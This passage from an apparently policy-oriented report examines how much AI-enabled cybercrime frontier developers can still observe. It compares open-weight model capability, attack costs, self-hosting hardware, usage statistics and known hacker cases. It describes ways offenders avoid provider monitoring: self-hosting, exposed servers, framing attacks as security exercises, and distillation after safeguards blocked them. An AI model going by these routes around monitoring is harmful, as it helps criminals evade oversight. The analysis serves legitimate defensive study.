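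If open-weight developers depend on distillation, action against it could lengthen the lag. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at exploits than the leading American models. It also reports that a US official, Michael Kratsios, has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling an Anthropic model. A White House memorandum from April 2026 argued that distilled models only appear to match the originals on select benchmarks. If that is right, the real lag is longer than it appears from public tests.

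Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. eWeek reports that Z.AI attributes GLM-5.3's hacking skills to its own later stages of training. But Z.AI's employees also distilled an older Claude model after Fable's safeguards stopped them, so distillation may have contributed too. Blocking distillation of only the newest models may therefore slow a developer without stopping it.

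Chinese developers may affect the lag most by deciding which weights to publish. Epoch AI's table lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. If Moonshot and Z.AI also offered their best models only through an API, the open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese AI kept improving. But offenders could still use the Chinese APIs, so American developers would see their activity again only if they returned to American models.

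So far, Moonshot and Z.AI have mostly kept publishing their weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a licence that requires some companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but exempts internal use. Such terms can affect a large inference host, but won't deter a criminal. Z.AI gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. According to Baptista and Chen, it argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. A developer that sees openness as its advantage over Mythos is unlikely to stop publishing weights without pressure from its government or a serious incident.

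American developers' caution can shorten the lag. Axios reported in August 2026 that some of them were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese developers pressed ahead. If closed models don't improve for six weeks while open-weight models do, the lag shrinks by up to six weeks. If a developer finishes a model but withholds it, the effective lag shrinks but the lag in ability doesn't.

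## What it costs to run a capable open-weight model

An open-weight model that is good enough for a crime still costs money to run. An offender can buy tokens from an inference host or the model's developer, rent chips and run the model himself, or buy his own hardware. Only renting chips or owning hardware keeps his requests out of every model provider's logs. Most published figures on the falling cost of open-weight models are token prices, which measure what an offender would pay after leaving Claude or ChatGPT for another provider but don't measure the cost of working unobserved.

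### The price of an attack in tokens

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. At the developers' own list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs between pairs of models on narrow hacking tasks, counting only the tasks that both models solved every time.

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model | Price ratio | Result |
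|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | Opus 4.5: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 | About equally far |
| Network attack | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 | DeepSeek got less far |
| Narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 | Both solved it |
| Narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 | Both solved it |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 at about half the price, but Opus 4.6 got further than either. None of these models took over the whole network, so these are prices per attempt, and nobody can work out the price of a successful attack from them. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but those runs would be useless if DeepSeek lacked a skill the attack needed. On tasks that both models could reliably do, DeepSeek gave the same result at a small fraction of the price.

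The actual bills may differ, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. But DeepSeek V4-Pro does seem to need little compute, in addition to having a low price. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4-Pro agents at once, compared with 30 to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents.

Some open-weight models are only slightly cheaper than closed ones. The investor Tunguz compared prices in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that sells data on chip prices, finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. At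 some levels of ability, though, a closed model is cheaper.

The saving matters most to offenders who attack many targets for a small gain each. Choosing GLM-5.2 over Opus saves $39 per run, which matters little to a thief who hopes to make $100,000. But a criminal who made one full run against each of 10,000 small businesses would pay $850,000 with Opus, $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $11,900 with DeepSeek.

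### How fast token prices fall

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI took five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on each (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the GPQA Diamond science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

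The price of a given level of performance falls by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴). The price falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down.

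Other researchers find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that list prices, adjusted for the models' ability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months. If the rate stayed constant, the price of an $85 attack run would change as follows.

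| Estimate | Fall per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | $6.50 | $0.50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | 10-fold | $8.50 | $0.85 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low | 5-fold | $17 | $3.40 |
| Zhu | 40% | $51 | $31 |

Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is closer to what a cost-conscious offender would pay. But Epoch AI's tests consist of exam questions and games, whereas a network attack takes thousands of steps, and a cheap model may waste many tokens along the way. Zhu finds no clear fall in the price of a completed task, though his data cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result.

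AISI's prices suggest that how fast hacking gets cheaper depends heavily on the kind of hacking. GLM-5.2 came out almost seven months after Opus 4.5 and got equally far in the network attack for 1.8 times less, a fall of slightly under threefold a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and cost 45 times less on the narrow tasks that both could solve. Two pairs of models can't establish a trend, but easy hacking tasks may be getting cheaper much faster than long attacks.

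Cheaper tokens don't necessarily favour open-weight models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that closed models also get cheaper at any given level of performance, and thinks this makes open models less of a threat to closed-model developers. If Opus and GLM-5.2 both became 13 times cheaper, GLM-5.2 would still cost about half as much as Opus, but the saving per run would shrink from $39 to $3. Offenders would then have less financial reason to leave a monitored model, unless they were running attacks in very large numbers.

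### A working exploit for about $1,000

AISI's models attacked a simulated network. In the Firefox experiment, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 attack real software that about 200 million people use. The model took advantage of the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). During that time, anyone can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using.

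To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, the researchers worked offline, gave the model only information that was public when each version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version.

The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building the test environment and running early trials, or about $17,000 for each of six versions. An attacker who had to repeat this preparation would need a large payoff or many victims to recover the cost, but one who bought or copied a finished setup would pay much less.

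Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome. All of them failed, but Ament and colleagues think that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Later attacks on Firefox may cost more, because the attacks on its newest versions relied on a second, undisclosed flaw. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

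The experiment cost so little partly because Epoch AI bought tokens through APIs from providers, including Z.AI, that could have seen the work. None of them refused or blocked it, although the researchers behaved just as a real attacker would, except that they described the task as a security exercise. To keep providers from seeing his requests, an attacker would have to run GLM-5.3 on his own server.

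### Renting a server

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 744 gigabytes at one byte each. The server needs more memory for the text the model is working on. According to the cloud company Spheron, running the model takes eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. GLM-5.3 is almost exactly the same size. vLLM is software for running models, and its guide *GLM 5.3* lists eight H200s as the standard set-up. Spheron charged $5.52 an hour per chip on 31 October 2026, or $44.16 an hour for the server. At that rate, renting the server for the 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 had for each Firefox version would cost between $530 and $2,120, although one server might not process as many tokens in that time as Epoch AI bought.

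Whether renting a server is cheaper than buying tokens depends on how busy the renter keeps it. Lambda, another cloud company, measured GLM-5.2 on a server with eight of the newer B200 chips, sending it 32 requests at a time. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input and produced 2,048 tokens of output. The server processed 7,270 tokens a second, or about 26 million an hour, and a fifth of them were output.

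GLM-5.2's list price is $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. For this mix of 80% input and 20% output, the average is $2.00 per million, so an hour's worth of tokens would cost about $52 to buy. Opus 4.8, at $5 and $25, averages $9.00 per million. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry, gives a retail rent of $2.60 an hour per B200, or $20.80 for eight, in *Running GLM-5 on B200*. Since Spheron charged twice as much for an older chip in October, the table also includes a price of $44.16 an hour for the B200 server. The table assumes the renter pays for all 24 hours of the day.

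| | Rent of $20.80 an hour | Rent of $44.16 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at full load | $0.79 | $1.69 |
| Daily volume at which renting beats GLM-5.2's API | 250 million tokens (40% of capacity) | 530 million tokens (84%) |
| Daily volume at which renting beats Opus 4.8's API | 55 million tokens (9%) | 118 million tokens (19%) |

Few organisations use their servers enough to undercut the price of GLM-5.2's API. aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from a benchmarking project of the Belgian research institute imec, cites data showing that companies running models for their own programmers typically use 15% to 22% of the chips' capacity. At 20%, the cheaper server in the table would cost about $4 per million tokens, twice the API price. But an attacker doesn't have to pay for idle time, since he can rent a server by the hour and start dozens of attacks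 at once.

AI agents use a server differently than Lambda's test did. They pause to run programs, and aistack got only about 170 tokens a second from GLM-5.2 with 16 coding sessions on eight B200s. Agents also resend much of the same text at every step, and hosts charge far less for repeated input. For GLM-5.2, the price is $0.26 per million tokens instead of $1.40. This discount probably explains why AISI's runs cost only $0.46 per million tokens.

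A self-hosted server can also reuse work on repeated text if its software is good enough. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.3 on B300* reports 34,534 tokens a second per chip for coding agents, compared with about 900 in Lambda's test. At the faster speed, a million tokens cost under two cents at the rates the largest cloud companies pay. An offender is unlikely to match this with one server and standard software, so his break-even point could be well above or below the table's figures.

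Self-hosting can be worth the money even when it costs more than the API, because it keeps requests out of a provider's logs. Ten hours on the B200 server would cost between $208 and $442, far less than the $6,000 that the data thief in the earlier example expected to lose from detection. The rent is therefore no great obstacle for serious offenders. It matters more to petty fraudsters, who make little from each victim and have less to fear from a ban.

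### Owning the hardware

Someone who rents GPUs still leaves a payment record with the cloud company, while someone who owns them leaves no record after the purchase. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B200 GPU at $1.73 an hour for the largest cloud companies. Eight of them cost about $121,000 a year at that rate, and a small buyer would probably pay more. A successful ransomware gang can afford that, but most fraudsters can't.

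Compressing a model allows it to run on cheaper machines. Pipeshift's *How to Deploy GLM-5.2 for Low-Latency Inference* puts the version of GLM-5.2 that stores most parameters in four bits at about 465 gigabytes. That would barely fit in four desktop machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each. At the prices in Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026), the four machines would cost about $14,000 to $19,000.

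Such a system would be slow. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so the compressed version has to read about 25 gigabytes from memory per token. Nvidia's DGX Spark, one of these desktops, reads 273 gigabytes a second. If the four machines took turns, they could produce at most 11 tokens a second for a single request, while Lambda's server produced about 50 a second for each of 32 simultaneous requests. An offender could write scam messages at that speed, but a long attack would take days.

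An ordinary gaming computer can run only a much smaller model. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI in August 2025, is that such models trail the frontier by about a year. If that still holds, a model with the general ability Mythos Preview had in April 2026 should run on a consumer graphics card by about April 2027.

That date is uncertain because Epoch AI estimated it before the jump in ability in April and before memory became scarce. Smaller models were also still well behind in aistack's tests in the summer of 2026, where the model that fitted on a single chip solved about a third of 64 coding tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 each solved 40. Long attacks may also need more memory than a small card has, because the model has to keep more text in its context.

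### Scarce memory, larger models and the skill needed

Self-hosting has become more expensive in some ways during 2026 because AI data centres and desktop machines need the same memory chips, which are in short supply. Digital Matters reports that Framework's 128-gigabyte desktop rose from $1,999 at its announcement in February 2025 to $3,449 in October 2026, when it was out of stock. Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 and blamed the memory shortage. In March, Apple stopped selling the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio, which could have held the compressed GLM-5.2 on its own.

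Rental chips are getting scarcer too. Nvidia announced the A100, a data-centre chip, in 2020. Ornn found that customers were renting 74% of available A100s in March 2026 and 90% in September. Short-term rental prices rose 20% over the same months. Old data-centre chips therefore aren't becoming a cheap way to run models.

Token prices didn't rise in the same way. Anthropic cancelled a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. While that difference in prices lasts, the shortage gives offenders a reason to stay on services that somebody could monitor. But the shortage may ease. Stewart reports that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, and Digital Matters saw the first price cut on one kind of memory in late September.

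The best open-weight models are also getting larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion, each more than three times as many as GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so aistack had to move from eight B200s to eight B300s, which cost about 20% more. On the larger server, Kimi K3 ran 16 sessions at once, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2, and took 38 minutes to complete a typical task, compared with 26. Kimi K3's weights already take up only about four bits per parameter, so compressing them further would probably damage the model.

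That growth affects home users far more than people who rent. Renting eight slightly better chips adds a few dollars an hour, but no desktop machine comes close to holding 1.4 terabytes. Smaller models are still available, such as a "Flash" version of GLM-5.3 that Spheron lists at 320 billion parameters, under half the size of the full model.

The skill needed to self-host a model depends on the hardware. On a standard server, a single command starts GLM-5.3, according to vLLM's guide. Cheaper machines need more work. The software company Helix got GLM-5.3-Flash running on four workstation graphics cards, at 64 tokens a second for a single request. The model passed four of five tests of its ability to work as an agent, but Helix judged that the software wasn't ready for regular use.

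Offenders who lack the skill to run a server could use one that someone else runs for them, as Saxe predicts they will. A single offender would struggle to keep a rented server busy enough to make it cheaper than GLM-5.2's API, but a seller with many customers could. With 32 customers sending requests at once, each would pay between $0.65 and $1.38 an hour, plus the seller's profit.

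## What usage data say about where AI work is done

Offenders choose from the same models as everyone else, so data on ordinary use are a starting point for estimating the share of malicious use that developers can see. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to closed models and inference hosts, most tokens went to open-weight models in 2026. But surveys of American businesses find that most tokens, and nearly all the money, still go to closed models.

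### A study of 100 trillion tokens

The most detailed public study of which models people choose is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter's records, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They saw only metadata, such as the model, the number of tokens and the country of the customer's billing address, and not what anyone wrote. They inferred what people used the models for from topic labels that OpenRouter had given to a random 0.25% of requests.

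Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Much of the growth came from Chinese open-weight models, whose weekly share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13% over the year, about the same as open-weight models from other countries, while closed models from outside China averaged 70%. Use jumped when strong open-weight models were released and remained high afterwards, which suggests that developers were using them for real work and not just trying them.

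### The shift in 2026

In a later snapshot by Tunguz, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that he could classify as open or closed. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models processed 53% of all tokens on the platform (111 trillion of 210 trillion) in the week to 22 November 2026.

The national totals are rough. For the week of 5–11 October, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones, out of 172 trillion. That leaves 39% for the rest of the world, which is far too much. The totals probably include only models near the top of OpenRouter's ranking, so both countries' true shares are probably higher. This would also explain why the Chinese total jumped by 51% in a week when all traffic grew by less than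 4%.

American companies also shifted towards Chinese models. According to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026), these models received 4.5% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, puts the share at about 58% in mid-July, after a brief rise to 63% at the start of the month. CNBC's peak is lower presumably because its data ended before that rise.

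凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) describes two of the companies that switched. Lindy, a 25-person start-up, was spending more on AI than on salaries. In June it replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model, and it says its costs fell by about 95%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers, and moved routine work such as reviewing code and summarising documents off OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Its spending on AI fell by nearly half while its token use kept growing. Offenders who combine models could save money in the same way, by using a frontier developer's systems only for the difficult parts.

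### Why OpenRouter exaggerates the shift

OpenRouter carries a small part of all AI traffic. In *State of AI*, a post announcing the study, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) say that OpenRouter processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. If a third of OpenRouter's tokens went to open-weight models, adding OpenAI's API to the total cuts the open-weight share from 33% to about 3.5%. The 3.5% figure is too low because it leaves out every host that sells open-weight models directly, but the drop shows that OpenRouter's split is a poor guide to the whole market. OpenRouter has since grown to about 30 trillion tokens a day, and the rest of the market has also grown a great deal.

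Its customers are also unusual, because they are mostly developers who can change models by editing a line of code and who compare prices often. A bank with a contract for Claude has little reason to use a router, and the hundreds of millions of people who use the ChatGPT app don't go through one.

Counting tokens adds to the distortion because a cheap token counts as much as an expensive one. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. People also use cheap tokens more freely, and they increasingly use agents, which account for 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and can keep running without supervision. A few heavy customers can therefore move the figures. Aubakirova and colleagues traced a May 2025 spike in one of their measures largely to a single account.

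### What businesses use and pay for

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) is the latest of the investment firm's yearly reports on business spending on AI. It draws on a September poll of 400 American decision-makers responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

The poll shows a much smaller shift. Open-weight models' share of the tokens used by American businesses rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*. Their share of spending is lower because their tokens are less expensive, averaging $0.13 per million compared with $0.70 for closed models. Of every 100 million tokens, the 19 million open-weight ones cost about $2.50 and the 81 million closed ones about $57, so open-weight models get 4% of the money.

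Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 95% of the money that businesses spend on AI APIs, with 55% going to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google. Chinese models receive 89% of the small amount that businesses spend on open-weight models.

These figures also suggest that OpenRouter handles under 4% of all tokens. 观察者网 puts open-weight use at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. If that is the 19%, the total is about 15,000 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter processed 127 trillion in the week of 7–13 September, which is roughly 540 trillion a month. The estimate is rough because reports differ on what the 19% covers. 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) calls it a share of "platform" tokens, but the platform can't be OpenRouter, where the open-weight share is more than three times as high.

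Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a report that shows Anthropic leading. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, published a survey of 100 of the world's largest companies in January (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). It put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending on models. Each survey put a company its publisher had invested in first, although the eight months between the surveys and their different samples could explain part of that. The two surveys agree on open-weight models. The Decoder reports that these models had not caught on among the companies in the January survey, more than a third of which preferred closed ones.

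Payment records from Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, also show a modest change. In July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI were paying a platform that gives access to open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). This is a share of businesses, not of usage, so a company that tries such a platform once counts as much as one that moves all its work there.

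The trend still favours open-weight models. Over the year to September, businesses' use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold, while their use of closed models grew 12.1-fold. If both kept growing at those rates, open-weight models would account for about 30% of tokens by September 2027. Growth that fast is unlikely to continue, but the open-weight share could keep rising as long as open-weight use grows faster than closed use.

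### Open-weight use that somebody could see

Much open-weight use still passes through companies that could log it. All open-weight traffic on OpenRouter passes through both OpenRouter and either a host or the model's developer. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some users host Chinese models themselves, but that many pay companies such as Featherless to run them, to keep their data in the United States. Even companies that retrain open-weight models rarely do it alone. In Menlo's report, 10% of AI developers retrained models in 2026, and 91% of those relied on an outside partner.

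OpenRouter's topic labels show that screening this traffic is technically possible. A company that can sort a sample of requests into programming and roleplay could also look for phishing messages or exploit code. This traffic is outside the observable share, but a government or an industry agreement could make some of it observable, which isn't possible for self-hosted use.

### Use that leaves no provider with a record

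Aubakirova and colleagues note that their data exclude models that people host themselves, and that many developers run open-weight models locally to avoid paying for an API. On OpenRouter, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share among open-weight models during 2025. Customers may have wanted better models, but models this small also fit on a home computer, so some customers may have started running them at home instead of paying a host.

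Download counts are one partial sign of self-hosting. A site such as Hugging Face can count how often people download a model's weights from it, but a server that downloads the same file every time it restarts inflates the count, and the site can't count copies that people share directly. A single download may serve a hobbyist for an afternoon or an inference host with thousands of customers.

Researchers can also scan the internet for machines that run Ollama, a free program for self-hosting models, or similar software. A scan finds only machines whose owners have left them open to the internet, often by mistake, so it misses anything behind a firewall, including the server of any reasonably careful offender. It also doesn't show how much anyone uses the machines it finds. Exposed servers are themselves a problem, because an offender can send them requests and so use an open-weight model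 with no provider watching and without paying for hardware.

The usage data also have a large gap in China. The Menlo and Ramp figures cover American businesses. Over half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, and Asia's share of its tokens has risen from about 13% to 31%, but its data don't include people in China who use DeepSeek's own app. Since Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, the major American developers probably see a smaller share of AI work worldwide than they do at home.

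### From use to misuse

Even a perfect count of ordinary use wouldn't give the observable share of misuse, because offenders may choose differently from other people. Let u be the share of ordinary use that runs on the major developers' systems. Let r be how many times more common misuse is, per unit of use, everywhere else. The share of misuse on the major developers' systems is then

u / (u + r(1 − u))

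If offenders choose models as everyone else does, r is 1 and the two shares are equal. If they favour unlogged models, r is above 1, and if they favour the best-known apps even more than other people do, r is below 1. The table uses the closed share of use as a stand-in for u.

| Measure of ordinary use in 2026 | Closed share | Share of misuse if r = 0.5 | If r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 31% | 47% | 8% |
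| American businesses' tokens | 81% | 90% | 46% |
| American businesses' spending on models | 96% | 98% | 83% |

Usage data alone therefore allow almost any value from 8% to 98%, and the values of r are only illustrations. The closed share also overstates u somewhat, because it includes closed Chinese models and traffic on cloud platforms that send the developer no logs, and it leaves out self-hosting. If self-hosted work that the business survey doesn't count made up a tenth of all work, the 81% would fall to 73%.

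The best row to start from depends on the offender. A hacker who runs agents through an API resembles an OpenRouter customer, because he has no long contract, watches his costs and can switch models in a minute. A man who writes romance scams on his phone resembles the users of consumer apps, and none of the three rows covers them.

The share of misuse that developers can see also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or in individual acts. The 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one simulated network attack would be enough for about 250,000 scam messages of 300 words each. If a few hackers moved to open-weight models and every scammer stayed on ChatGPT, developers could lose sight of most misuse measured in tokens while still seeing nearly all of the individual acts.

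Roleplay data hint at how people behave when a model's filters block what they want. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, and about 15% of roleplay tokens involved adult content. Closed models' share of roleplay fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% late in the year, while they kept most of the programming use. Aubakirova and colleagues think looser content filters are part of what attracts roleplay users to open-weight models. Nearly all of this use is legal, but someone who wants forbidden content has even more reason to leave closed models. Price may also explain some of the shift, since people who chat with a fictional character for fun have little need for the most capable model.

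There is also evidence that many people keep using the same models. Comparing models on OpenRouter, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Because that comparison covers different models at one time, it doesn't show what customers do when a rival gets cheaper. The rush to Chinese models in 2026 suggests that many developers respond to price.

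## Which models known offenders have used

Usage data can't show how much more common misuse is outside the major developers' systems than on them. Reports on known offenders are another source of evidence, since many name the model used. But a company's threat report covers only users of its own models whom it caught, and usually only the cases it chose to publish.

Suppose 1,000 hackers use AI, half on the major developers' models and half on models they host themselves. If developers catch a tenth of the hackers on their systems, they have 50 cases to report. If outside investigators find 1% of all hackers, they find five of each kind. The public record then contains 60 cases, and 55 of them (92%) involve a major developer's model, although the true share is 50%. The outsiders' ten cases match the true share only because this example assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find both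 kinds of hacker.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of cases comes from a single developer, Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators identified the accounts.

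Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which was the sum of scores for how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential damage. Someone who built working malware can therefore score high even without a known victim. The total measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. Such use was still unusual. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between machines on a victim's network, and their average score was 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. Far more accounts (69%) used it to prepare for attacks, mostly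 by writing malware.

The share could also have risen because low-risk hackers left. If about three-fifths of them had moved to other models while the number of higher-risk accounts stayed the same, the higher-risk share would still have risen from 33% to 56%. Anthropic says the number of offenders is growing, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the study has no data on people who left Claude or never used it, so it can't show which models hackers prefer.

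### Attacks that outsiders found

Outside investigators often learn about an attacker's AI use because he made a mistake. The hacker in Addis Ababa attacked from a compromised server belonging to a friend of the researchers who later exposed him. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, he relied mostly on Claude and made only limited use of OpenAI's model.

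The attacker also got his Claude installation from someone else, a software developer whose entire server he copied to his own machine on 16 February 2026. The logs show both men using the same installation, so Anthropic probably received requests for ordinary website design and for break-ins from what looked like one customer.

Two other investigations found offenders using similar tools. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports on a lone hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security found that he had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900. Its operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw, another program for running AI agents.

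Claude Code can run with another company's model, so finding it on an attacker's server doesn't prove that the attacker used Claude. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes such a case from June. Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the sessions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the decisions and wrote the scripts. The attackers broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries. If every request went to DeepSeek, Anthropic could not see any of this activity, even though the attackers were using its software.

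The hacker whom Unit 42 investigated also chose DeepSeek. He used Claude Code only to test his connection. He may have used OpenAI's Codex for more, since he gave it full access to the folders where he developed exploits, but no chat logs survive. DeepSeek looked for targets and attacked them on its own but failed to break into any. The confirmed thefts came from attacks he ran by hand. Unit 42 learned all this because the AI agent exposed his entire home folder to the internet when asked to start a file server.

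Sometimes investigators discover that an attacker used AI but not which model. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) covers VoidLink, a sophisticated set of malware for Linux systems that the company first thought a team had built. Leaked files showed that one developer had produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with TRAE SOLO, a coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance. Check Point doesn't name the model the tool was running, so it's unclear whether a frontier developer could have seen any of the work.

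The LAMEHUG malware, which Google has studied, sends requests to an AI model, and whoever runs that model can see them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the malware but doesn't name the model.

The largest outside collection of hackers' prompts comes from Cisco Talos, which analysed logs that offenders had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these offenders mostly used closed models. But Talos got the logs from machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so closed models probably dominate the sample. In the earlier example, if outsiders were twice as likely to notice a hacker who used such tools, they would find ten hackers on closed models and five who self-hosted, and would estimate the share on closed models at 67% instead of 50%.

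Outsiders found evidence of which model the hackers mainly used in five of the campaigns here, excluding Talos' collection, VoidLink and LAMEHUG. Three ran mainly on Claude or OpenAI's models, assuming the Bissa operator used Claude Code with Claude, and two ran mainly on DeepSeek. Even if these five were a random sample, the true share of hacking campaigns run mainly on the major developers' models could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

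It is unclear whether hackers favour the major developers' models more or less than other customers do, because the answer depends on which customers they are compared with. Closed models account for 81% of the tokens American businesses use, but only 31% of those used through OpenRouter. If 60% of hacking runs on the major developers' models, then hacking is about three times as common per token on other models by the first measure, and about three times as common on the major developers' models by the second.

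### Signs of self-hosting

None of those five campaigns is known to have used a self-hosted model. The evidence that hackers use such models comes mainly from forums and from servers that other people left open.

The criminals who doubted AI's usefulness in Dupont and colleagues' study, mentioned earlier, were talking between January and July 2025. By early 2026, Check Point Research found people of all skill levels trying to host models themselves to avoid bans and keep their work private. They installed models including OpenHermes 2.5 and an uncensored version of WizardLM, and asked them for ransomware, phishing kits and other malicious code.

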